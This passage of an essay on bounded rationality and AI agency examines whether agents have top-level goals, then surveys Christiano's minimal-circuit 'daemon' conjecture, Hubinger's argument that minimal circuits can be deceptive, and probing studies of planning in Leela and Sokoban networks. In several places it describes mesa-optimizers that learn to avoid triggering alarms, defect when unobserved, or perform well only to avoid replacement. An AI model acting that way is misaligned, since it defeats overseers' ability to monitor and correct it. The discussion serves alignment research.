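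Thorstad adds the case of a mother who borrows too much because more urgent problems take up her attention, and her family then loses its home. He argues that her family can blame her, so she must have acted irrationally. This step is less convincing, because people sometimes blame each other for choices that were reasonable at the time.

The second strategy, indirection, judges an action by the thinking that produced it. Herbert Simon took this approach when he called behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the hotel booking is rational because the method used to choose it was rational. Thorstad's main objection uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

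People who give the wrong answer have used a quick method when they should have calculated. Their policy for when to calculate may still be a good one, since the only way to catch every such error is never to trust a quick method. Thorstad cites evidence that people tend not to make this mistake when the puzzle has different numbers, which suggests that they usually notice when they need to calculate on similar problems. It seems right to call the answer and the quick method irrational but the policy rational. Indirection rules this out because it makes the answer rational whenever the policy is.

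Thorstad's alternative, which he calls level separation, is to judge the action and each level of deliberation separately. He also uses it to answer the regress. At each level, the rational option is the best one available, not just one that is good enough. The verdicts can differ because the effort of deliberating counts against a method of choosing hotels but not against a particular hotel. Thorstad also holds that the rationality of the process usually deserves at least as much attention as the rationality of the action. In the last of Rosie's cases, level separation implies that she was right not to reconsider but installed the wrong tube.

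Bratman's own account of reconsidering plans is closer to indirection. As Cariani explains, Bratman holds that it is rational to keep a plan without reflection if doing so results from habits of reconsideration that are reasonable to have. Bratman also conjectures that a broader version of this two-tier approach may suit the design of artificial planners better than it suits people.

Railton judges an act separately from the character that produces it. In his example, Juan and his wife, Linda, live in different cities, and one week he makes an extra trip because she seems depressed. He knows that giving the fare to charity to pay for a village well would do more good, and he could do that if he tried. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly. But to be someone who would have stayed home, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might become cynical and do less good over his lifetime.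 So the best character Juan could have may sometimes lead him to knowingly act against his goal.

This is a problem for the claim that a goal governs a habit if the agent would correct the habit when the two conflict, because Juan notices the conflict and doesn't correct it. His goal can govern his character as a whole, since he would try to change his character if he thought it did more harm than good, but the goal doesn't govern this trip. A designer who wants an agent's goal to prevail in every important case needs the agent both to notice conflicts and to act on them.

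### What a rough alarm is worth

An alarm that is itself a rule of thumb can still be worth having. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 options that conflict with its plans. Ten of them would save it 50 minutes each, the rest are useless, and it takes 2 minutes to consider an option properly. Considering all of them takes 2,000 minutes and saves 500. With an alarm that picks out eight of the ten good options and 50 of the useless ones, the agent deliberates for 116 minutes and saves 400, for a net gain of 284 minutes. But if the alarm takes 18 seconds to check each option, the checks take 300 minutes, which is more than the 284 gained, and the agent would do better to ignore every option.

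The alarm takes little computation because it only has to detect that something may be wrong, while deliberation has to find out what to do instead. Thorstad mentions a popular theory that people monitor their own thinking largely through feelings that arise as they think, without forming beliefs about their methods. Such an alarm needs no further deliberation to set it off, so it doesn't restart the regress.

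How much an alarm protects an agent depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the habit it monitors. If a habit goes wrong once in 100 uses and the alarm misses a fifth of those errors, the agent overlooks one error in every 500 uses. But if the habit and the alarm rely on the same false belief, the alarm may miss every error. Pettit lists signs that could alert people to a threat to their interests, such as an unfamiliar situation, a bad past experience, a change in their own behaviour or the sight of similar people doing better. None of these would reveal a familiar habit that had always done slight harm to everyone who had it.

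The average error rate also doesn't measure how much each error matters. Bratman and colleagues want the override to make wrong responses as rare as possible, other things being equal. But as Railton notes in discussing moral habits, how often an agent acts rightly is decisive only when the stakes are the same each time. If each of the two good options the alarm missed had been a chance to save 1,000 minutes, the agent would have lost far more time than the alarm saved.

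A goal on standby therefore still depends on design, because someone has to choose the signs that set off the alarm. Those signs stand in for the goal as piece values stand in for winning at chess. An alarm that went off whenever a chess program was about to lose its queen would be useful in ordinary chess, but in Antichess it would interrupt the program's best moves. Pettit's posts work because the ball has no tendency to avoid them. A mesa-optimizer with its own objective might learn which signs set off the alarm and avoid producing them. The alarm's record with ordinary mistakes would then be weak evidence of whether it would catch the mesa-optimizer.

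## The case that there is no top-level goal for the parts to escape

An alarm can protect an agent's goal only if the agent has one, and many efficient agents may not. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, as part of the problem its designer has to solve. They judge an agent by what it does, and they say this leaves room for the view that a system can do the right thing without planning or reasoning. Sceptics about central goals go further and hold that an agent's behaviour can come entirely from parts that respond to the situation, so there is no higher goal for a part to serve or work against.

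### Acting without a plan

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots out of layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, with no central planner. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Brooks's position as the claim that the world is its own best model. An agent that keeps sensing and acting can consult the world directly, so it doesn't need an internal model of it.

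Philip Agre and David Chapman applied a similar idea to Pengo, a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays the game without an explicit model of its world. The cubes slide only horizontally or vertically, so the penguin needs one that is in line with the bee. In an example from *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988), no cube is in line, but one would be if the penguin kicked it to the right and it stopped against another cube. A conventional planner would list four steps: walk to the cube, kick it right, walk to the top of it and kick it down. It would then have to keep checking that the list still applied.

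Pengi decides afresh at every moment instead of making a list, although its decisions can take into account what might happen next. A circuit of logic gates with no memory makes the decisions. The visual system keeps track of a few things by their role in the game, such as "the bee I am chasing", and different bees can fill that role at different times. Agre and Chapman think this kind of improvisation makes better use of opportunities. For example, someone going to the kitchen for a pen may pass one on a desk, and no planner could list every such opportunity in advance.

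An agent without plans may still have goals, and Agre and Chapman themselves describe such activity as goal-directed. A second program, Blockhead, shows more clearly where the goal can be. Chapman presented it in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) to answer Matthew Ginsberg, who had argued that a program that maps each situation directly to an action would have to be impossibly large. Blockhead copies a stack of lettered blocks using 152 logic gates and a simple visual system. One of its problems had 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10^56 ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in every arrangement.

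Blockhead does this with a few markers that point to places in the image. One marker sits on the block to copy next, and Blockhead uses another to find a block with the same letter elsewhere. If other blocks are on top of that one, Blockhead moves them to the table without recording what they are. It then adds the matching block to the new stack and moves the first marker up. When that marker reaches empty space, the copy is complete.

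Blockhead contains no description of the finished stack. Its goal is partly in its wiring and partly in the stack it copies, so the same circuit will build a different stack if it is given a different one to copy. A designer who wanted the letters in reverse order would have to change the circuit. Chapman calls Blockhead trivial, and its visual system reads the simulation's data directly instead of interpreting an image. He also accepts that Pengi works only in its own game, doesn't improve with practice and misses some kinds of new situation. The two programs show that skilled behaviour doesn't always need a central goal, but they show this only for narrow tasks whose structure the designer had already worked out.

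### Steering without searching

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, distinguishes two processes that people often call optimization. Selection evaluates many options and outputs one that scores well, as when an algorithm tests thousands of settings for a neural network. Control has only a single attempt, and each action changes what it can do next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course as it flies and can't go back to try another.

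A thermostat shows how much searching a controller can avoid. If a heater can be on or off in each minute of an eight-hour night, there are more than 10^144 possible heating schedules. The thermostat compares the temperature with its setting once a minute and switches the heater on or off, without evaluating any of those schedules.

The thermostat's setting represents its target, but a controller doesn't have to represent its target at all. Demski points out that an observer may have to infer what a controller is steering towards. The observer can measure the controller's success against several different utility functions, none of which has to be the correct one. The goal then belongs to the observer's description of the system, which is the most exact form of the sceptics' point.

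Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers only selection, so a trained network that steers without searching is not a mesa-optimizer, however strongly it steers. Demski thinks such a network could still do serious harm, though not by working out a plan to deceive its developers.

The two processes also combine. A chess program selects among lines of play in its search, but it has only one attempt at the actual game. Training is a selection process that can produce a controller, so a network's behaviour may result from a search that compared outcomes even if the network itself compares none. Experiments would have to settle whether trained networks search internally.

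### Values that depend on the situation

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner offer a theory of this kind about people, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes. In shard theory, a value is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this produces a "shard" that favours friendship in similar situations.

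Pope and Turner describe how a baby might come to value juice. Sugar triggers a reward, which makes the baby more likely to grab juice it sees. Once the baby can keep track of things out of sight, rewards also strengthen turning round to reach juice behind it. Later, this learned tendency to seek juice also favours whole plans that lead to juice. The baby never has to aim at the reward, because rewards strengthen the thoughts that came before them, and those thoughts were about juice.

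The theory can explain why people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. An agent with one fixed ranking of sweets, health and leisure could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. Avoiding the aisle makes sense if shards that favour health are active now, but seeing sweets would activate one that favours eating them. These shards conflict, but none of them has departed from a higher goal.

This behaviour fits other theories too. An agent whose only goal is to stay healthy, and that knows it has a weakness for sweets, would also avoid the aisle. Pope and Turner admit that not every finding fits their account, and mention an experiment on pigeons that seems to contradict their explanation of why people persist with failing projects.

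A central goal might also develop later. A participant in the discussion of *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* accepts the theory for very basic systems that learn from rewards, but wonders whether larger systems used for longer would develop higher-level goals. Pope and Turner's account gives some reason to think so. A baby that kept turning between the juice and a friendly adult would reach neither, so they expect learning to discourage switching back and forth. But the baby could learn to finish what it starts without ranking everything it values.

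### Coalitions and managers

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. In *Coalitional agency*, he returns to his earlier argument that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic, until each AI pursues one simple objective. He suggests that the AIs might prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps them, so an AI with several goals would have a reason to stop them from being merged into one.

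*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) keeps the hierarchy of goals but argues that each subgoal comes with implicit constraints against making the other subgoals much harder. For example, fetching cocoa powder for a cake is no use if the baker ruins the eggs or the oven on the way. This describes how a good subgoal works, but it doesn't explain what ensures that a subprocess respects the constraints. The money-making subprocess that Demski and Garrabrant imagine has lost them.

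*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a post by plex, replaces the distinction between final goals and subgoals with one between managed and unmanaged processes. Suppose an agent wants caffeine and starts a subprocess to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken, the agent may settle for tea, and the coffee subprocess should then stop instead of pushing the agent to go to a café. A managed subprocess works within limits, and its manager can modify it or shut it down, while an unmanaged process has no manager. The difference is one of degree, although plex's impression is that cases tend to cluster loosely around the two types.

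According to plex, a manager often blocks many useful ways of thinking to keep a subprocess away from a few forbidden options. The alternative is to choose subprocesses that already value honesty and cooperation, which need less supervision. The evidence for both claims is plex's own observation. Choosing trustworthy subprocesses also requires some way to recognize them.

In a comment on *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a reader says that parts can manage one another with no agent at the top, which brings the idea closer to the sceptics' position. Hunger can interrupt a person's work, a deadline can postpone lunch, and a worry about health can rule out both skipping a meal and staying up late. Because each part limits the others, one can get out of hand even if none is rightfully in charge.

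### Whether consistent choices require one goal

The usual reply is that an agent without a single goal will waste resources. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each trade it prefers. Starting with A, it swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up with A again, three pennies poorer. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, given some set of beliefs. If inconsistency wastes enough resources, training or competition might push agents towards satisfying those axioms.

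A coalition can violate expected utility theory for reasons that seem sensible. If two members want different plans, the coalition may prefer tossing a coin to choosing either plan, because the toss is fair. The theory doesn't allow this preference, since a coin toss between two plans can't be worth more than the better plan.

Members of such a coalition may have better options than picking a leader at random and all pursuing the leader's goal, so the possibility of doing that need not make the coalition unstable. Suppose each of two members gets 1 from its own plan and 0 from the other's, while a compromise gives each of them 0.8. A random leader would give each member only 0.5 on average, so both would prefer the compromise. An agent that simply added up the two members' gains would also choose the compromise. An agent made of parts with different goals can therefore behave as if it had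 one goal.

The coherence argument shows at most that an agent acts as if it had a single goal. This can justify describing the agent by such a goal, but it doesn't establish that the agent contains one. Richens and colleagues observe that Savage's axioms are strong and that most current AI systems don't satisfy them. They add that it may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. An agent's parts might also learn to work together smoothly enough to avoid every wasteful trade without any of them representing a goal for the whole agent.

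### What a general agent must know

Richens and colleagues make a stronger reply to Brooks, who thought an agent could do without an internal model. They prove that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, meaning that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities never change and there are at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, doesn't choose at random and takes a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can then estimate it with an error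 of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. An observer asks the agent to go left or right and then push the door 100 times. If it goes left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it goes right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A perfect agent goes right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. It switches at 70, so the observer can learn how often the door opens by varying k and watching the agent's first step, without looking inside the agent.

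A less competent agent's behavior reveals less, but longer goals can make up for this. If P is 0.7 and the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as an optimal agent on goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.07. An agent that succeeds only 10% as often as an optimal agent would have to handle goals of up to 801 subgoals to guarantee the same accuracy.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even though their agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or randomize their choices, and requires competence at far fewer goals. Some of the model can still be recovered from an agent that randomizes,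 though the estimates are less accurate than those from an agent that doesn't. For example, if one of two options succeeds more than 62.5% of the time and the other succeeds the rest of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 has to choose the better option more than half the time.

Pengi and Blockhead are not counterexamples, because neither can pursue a wide range of goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action and still reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. Brooks may therefore be right about agents with narrow or immediate tasks but wrong about general ones.

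The theorem is about models of the world, not goals. The observer supplies the goals, and the proof recovers the model from how the agent pursues them. An agent could meet every condition of the theorem and have no goal of its own, like a taxi driver who knows the whole city and goes wherever the passenger asks. Richens and colleagues also say their proof doesn't show how the agent uses its model, or whether it uses the model to plan.

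The theorem still matters for the sceptics' position, because an accurate model can serve any goal. A part of a general agent with access to the model might use it to pursue whatever that part favours, whether or not anything above it has a goal, while a faulty part of a narrow agent such as Blockhead can only do its small job badly.

### What the designer can still ask

If an agent has no top-level goal of its own, its parts can't work against that goal, but the agent can still fail to do what its designer wanted. A thermostat next to a hot lamp will leave the rest of the house cold, even though every component works as the manufacturer intended. The utility function in Russell and Subramanian's definitions still applies because it is defined outside the agent. It measures whether the whole system behaves as its designer wanted in the situations it encounters.

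But the remedies differ. To correct a bad habit with a standby goal, an agent must have such a goal and be able to act on it. In an agent made only of shards, or of parts that manage one another, an alarm could at most strengthen some parts against others. The designer would have to decide in advance which parts should prevail, or monitor the agent closely enough to intervene.

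## Whether saving computation favours parts with aims of their own

Limited computation could make parts with their own aims either more or less likely. A part that pursues a proxy doesn't have to work out what the proxy is for, so it may need less computation than a part that pursues the top-level goal. But a part that only pretends to share the goal has to work out when to pretend, which also takes computation. Theorists have asked which effect is larger in programs that use as little computation as possible, and experimenters have looked for planning inside trained networks.

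### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a program with aims of its own that solves the problem because doing so happens to serve them. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns input bits into output bits, and its size is the number of gates. For example, someone who searches for a program that has predicted well might find one that did so only because it had worked out that good predictors are selected. Under other conditions, it might make predictions that served its own aims.

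Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon of this kind. Suppose a daemon has 10,000 gates and uses 500 of them to decide whether to predict well. During the search the answer is always yes. Replacing those 500 gates with a fixed "yes" gives a circuit of about 9,500 gates that solves the problem equally well and can never decide to stop cooperating. The daemon was therefore not the smallest circuit.

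This is hard to turn into a proof, because the reasoning about whether to cooperate may not sit in 500 gates that anyone can find. In an extreme case, the daemon could be cryptographically obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that no efficient procedure can work out what its parts do. No efficient procedure could then turn the daemon into the smaller circuit, which rules out most of the obvious ways to prove the conjecture. One commenter correctly replied that the procedure doesn't have to be efficient, since the conjecture only requires a smaller circuit to exist. But a proof would still have to show that the circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it.

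Christiano thought the lack of a precise definition of a daemon was a more serious difficulty. Some problems also seem to require a daemon. For example, a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a game may have to contain a model of the opponent, and therefore an adversary. Christiano accepted that the conjecture would have to exclude such problems.

### Aims that lead to the goal and aims that the goal leads to

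Wei Dai applied the argument about evolution and limited computing power to Christiano's question. The smallest circuit that spreads its genes as well as a human does in some range of environments might save gates by wanting food and friends directly. It would still want them in other environments, so it would be a daemon.

Christiano agreed, and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon wants something that leads to the training goal, as eating leads to reproduction. A downstream daemon wants something that the training goal leads to. For example, it may want to survive the selection process and predict well because good predictions keep it in use. Christiano's argument for deleting gates applies only to downstream daemons, because only they have to reason from their own aim to the task. Adding such reasoning to an upstream daemon, such as the steps from food to reproduction,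 would make its circuit larger.

Saving computation therefore makes schemers less likely but can make proxies more likely. Christiano thought that upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones but also much easier to deal with, because testing in a wide range of situations may reveal where the proxy differs from the goal. A downstream daemon would look for the first chance to defect without its designers noticing.

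Christiano noted that people often describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. A program that wants food might learn that its designers will replace it if they discover what it wants, and then do its task well to survive. That reasoning would take extra computation, so a strict limit might prevent the change, but the limit would also have to leave enough for the task.

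### Hubinger's combined task

Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued against the conjecture in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). His argument concerns circuits that learn while they run. Suppose a circuit must handle many tasks, each consisting of some labelled pictures and a new picture to classify. The circuit could store a ready-made classifier for each task, or contain one learning procedure that builds a classifier from the labelled pictures. If each stored classifier took 2,000 gates and the learning procedure took a million, the learning procedure would be smaller than all the stored classifiers combined once there were more than 500 tasks.

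Hubinger assumes that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B first searches for a good policy and then runs it. He also assumes that for at least one task in the set, which he calls T_bad, the search finds a deceptive policy. He aims to construct a single task whose smallest circuit is also deceptive.

Each task has its own states, actions, starting conditions, rules for what happens next and rewards. The combined task, T\*, contains the states of all the original tasks, kept separate. It picks one of the n tasks at random, with equal probability, and starts it in the usual way. In each state, the circuit can take the actions of the task that state came from, and no action leads from one task to another. The rewards stay the same.

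If V_T(π) is the expected total reward of policy π on task T, then

V_T\*(π) = (V_T₁(π) + V_T₂(π) + … + V_Tₙ(π)) / n.

For example, a circuit that scores 0.9 on one task and 0.7 on another has an expected score of 0.8 when a coin toss chooses between them. So a circuit scores at least B on the combined task exactly when it averages at least B on the original set. The same circuit is therefore the smallest that meets either requirement, and by assumption it searches for policies. Hubinger calls a circuit deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one state. The combined task includes every state of T_bad, so its smallest circuit is deceptive.

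Selecting for a small circuit doesn't make that circuit select for small policies. Its internal search may instead favour simple policies, or ones it can find quickly. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". The circuit looks for a policy that works and runs it, but on some inputs the easiest policy to find is deceptive.

### How much the construction proves

A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception. Anyone could replace "is deceptive" with "outputs a zero first", or any other description of behaviour in a state, and the proof would still work. It also doesn't assume that the circuit searches. It needs only one environment in the set where the smallest circuit is deceptive. The converse is trivial, since a single task is also a set of one. So the theorem establishes that the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive if and only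 if the smallest circuit for a single task can be, but not whether either can be.

Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made more general, but replied that the discussion of search gives a plausible reason to believe the proof's assumptions. The case against Christiano's conjecture therefore depends on whether the smallest circuit for some set of tasks would learn, and whether its learning would go wrong.

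Rohin Shah doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all. People use machine learning to recognize pictures because they can't write the program themselves, but the smallest circuit needn't be one that anyone could find. If minimizing size removes the reasoning behind deception and keeps only its result, it should also remove a search and keep only the policy that the search would have found. If there were several tasks, the circuit could identify the task and run the right policy.

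Hubinger replied that this approach would fail on a large enough set of tasks. It is hard to imagine a smaller circuit for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function than one that moves downhill step by step. Shah accepted that a table of answers would fail there, but still expected good heuristics to do better than general learning, which is what one does "when you don't know enough about the problem". Nobody has proved either view, and the answer probably depends on how much structure the tasks share.

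Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to the original question, because a small circuit might learn internally and produce a deceptive optimizer. But he asked whether the search for small circuits was at fault or only "an innocent bystander". If the search is not at fault, designers might be able to require every internal search to take the same precaution. Suppose a model M, found by a safe search, runs an unsafe search for a second model X and reports X's prediction. A human evaluator who understands why safe searches are better would prefer a prediction from a model found by a safe search. If M's training depended on the evaluator's judgement, it would push M towards searching safely. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether this could work at every level.

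### Whether training favours search

Real training usually adjusts a network in small steps (gradient descent) rather than looking for the smallest circuit. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training tends to favour simple programs and that search is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, objected that a program with a short description can take an enormous amount of computation to run.

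His example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It may have the shortest description of any sorting method, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Human programmers often accept slow programs because their time is worth more than the computer's. But gradient descent adjusts a network whose size and number of steps the designers have already fixed. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If the network uses some of that computation to compare candidates, it has less left for running a better policy. He thinks gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage, so he expects trained networks to contain something more like a collection of heuristics.

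Vendrov limits the argument in several ways. It applies only to selection, which in Demski's sense means evaluating many options. It does not apply to control, so a trained network might still steer strongly towards a target. Training might also favour search in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random. Evolved designs had to be encoded in a small genome, which favours short descriptions, so the human case is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems.

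John Wentworth replied that Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow. He defines a search process as one that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution that scores well. Evaluating candidates one after another is the crudest way to do this. People working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and consider few complete solutions. Wentworth thinks many methods for making search efficient are general, so a network could have a search process that uses little computation and works on many problems.

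Vendrov would call a person who considers a few dozen possibilities "not very search-like". He also finds it strange to count as search methods that calculate the best answer directly, such as the standard way of solving a set of linear equations. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "search" means, but the definition affects the argument. Vendrov's point about wasted computation applies strongly to a network that lists and scores thousands of plans, but much less to the general problem-solving Wentworth describes. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe doesn't require a long list of candidates either, because a network that efficiently found good plans for a wrong objective would be at least as worrying as one that found them slowly.

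Some tasks seem to require search. One commenter described a game in which two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, after which the scrambling function SHA-256 replaces the string. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 after ten turns. There are 1,024 ways to play, and the function is designed to leave no pattern to exploit, so it is hard to see how a player could choose well without trying them. Shah replied that heuristics would be enough for any "realistic" task, but admitted having no definition of one.

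### Looking for plans inside networks

Experiments can test whether networks learn to search in particular tasks. Even if a network does search, it takes separate evidence to show that it searches for something other than its base objective, and further evidence to show that the need to save computation caused this.

Researchers often begin with a probe, a program they train to read some fact from a network's internal activity. A probe can mislead, because it might compute the fact itself or find information that the network never uses. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple, and they also change the internal activity to see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

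The chess program Leela provided early evidence that a neural network can learn to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes Leela's moves, without the search that programmers built around it. In positions where the network found a single best line, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Changing the activity at the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Some of its components also carried information between the squares of later and earlier moves.

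Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles that are difficult to judge without looking ahead, so their results show that the network can look ahead, but not that it usually does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, but that this varied greatly between positions. Looking ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributed the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

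### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

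Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board itself, which suggests that the network had already made these predictions. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and sometimes changed when they turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the predicted routes came to match its later moves more closely.

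To test whether the plans controlled the player's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They used what the probes had learned to alter the network's activity so that it represented the long route. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases. When the choice was how to push a box, the intervention worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of the same size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

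*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar network whose box pushes could be predicted up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes paced in circles before making an irreversible move, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers retrained it in a version of the game where standing still lost fewer points than moving, it stood still for more of these delays but spent about the same total time on them. Training had apparently taught the network to use moves as thinking time, without anyone building a controller to make that decision.

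Whether this network searches depends on the definition of search. Taufeeque and colleagues defined it as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network compared the values of complete plans, and concluded with low confidence that it didn't search in this sense.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that the network stores its plans in 59 of its 96 channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that matches the board, and in many of these 59 a high number at a square means "push the box in this direction from here". Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels at each step reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing those of the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing those of a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

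Other parts of the network extend each path a few squares at a time. When a path meets a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and remove its last few steps, so another path can replace it. If two paths lead away from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. The researchers understood this well enough to make a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

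This is at least a limited form of search, since the network builds competing partial plans, drops those that fail and acts on the one that wins. It works only for Sokoban, so it isn't general problem-solving in Wentworth's sense. It extends many paths at once, so it doesn't use up its computation budget by scoring one plan after another, as Vendrov feared a search would.

### Networks that act well without searching

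In other tasks a network can do very well without any search when it acts. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained networks to score the actions available in a planning problem. One kind of problem was Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. The training problems had at most 29 blocks, but the test problems had up to 488, with example solutions of up to 1,786 steps. The program solved all 90 test problems by taking the highest-scoring action at each step.

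Aichmüller and colleagues also used the same scores to guide a conventional search, which could examine up to 10,000 possibilities or run for an hour. The table gives the share of test problems each method solved in five of the ten competition domains.

| Domain | Taking the best-scoring action | Searching with the same scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% |
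| Floortile | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% |

Searching made the results worse in the first three domains. The large problems had so many possible actions that the search often ran out of time. The scores were also better at ranking the actions in one situation than at comparing situations far apart, and the search had to compare such situations. Searching helped in Sokoban. On a separate set of 1,000 smaller Sokoban levels with four boxes, the program solved 681 without searching and all 1,000 with it.

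The Blocksworld result supports Vendrov's view that a good policy can use computation better than search does. Blocksworld has an easy general method, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. A heuristic can therefore carry over to problems of any size. Sokoban has no such method, and it is one of the tasks in which search helps and networks learn to plan. This fits Vendrov's exception for tasks with few regularities, and Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which search is worthwhile when each situation needs a different policy.

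The Blocksworld network still depended on search during training. Aichmüller and colleagues found solutions to the training problems by searching, then trained the network on them. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues had earlier found something similar in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, which studied MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and plans by searching it. Across eight tasks, including Go on a small board, planning helped more while the program was learning than when it used what it had learned to act. So designers can sometimes limit search to training, where they choose its objective, and then use a network that has no separate search procedure. However, Aichmüller and colleagues did not look inside their networks, so they can't rule out that the networks do some planning each time they choose an action.

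Language models are harder to classify. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, plans ahead within a single line of text. The plans that models write down are weaker evidence. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model that learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning and wrote out its reasoning before each move. In one case the model described a board with one nought and six empty squares as having two noughts and one empty square, but still chose a best move, so the written reasoning can't have been all that produced it.

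A probe can exaggerate how much a language model plans. If it reads a plan one step at a time, it could infer each step from the one before and produce a coherent plan that the model never had. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this by using a probe that reads all the steps at once from the model's activity.

### What the Sokoban network is searching for

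A network that plans may still have the right objective. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela represents good future moves, as a network that served its base objective would. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) go further. They say that their Sokoban network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that its internal values differ from its reward, though only in "benign ways".

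In training, the player loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target and gains 10 for finishing the level. The numbers in the path channels don't fall as a path gets longer, as they would if the network represented this reward accurately. The network usually prefers short paths anyway, because paths grow at a limited speed and a short one tends to connect a box to a target first. The researchers could make the player choose the longer of two paths by interfering with this process.

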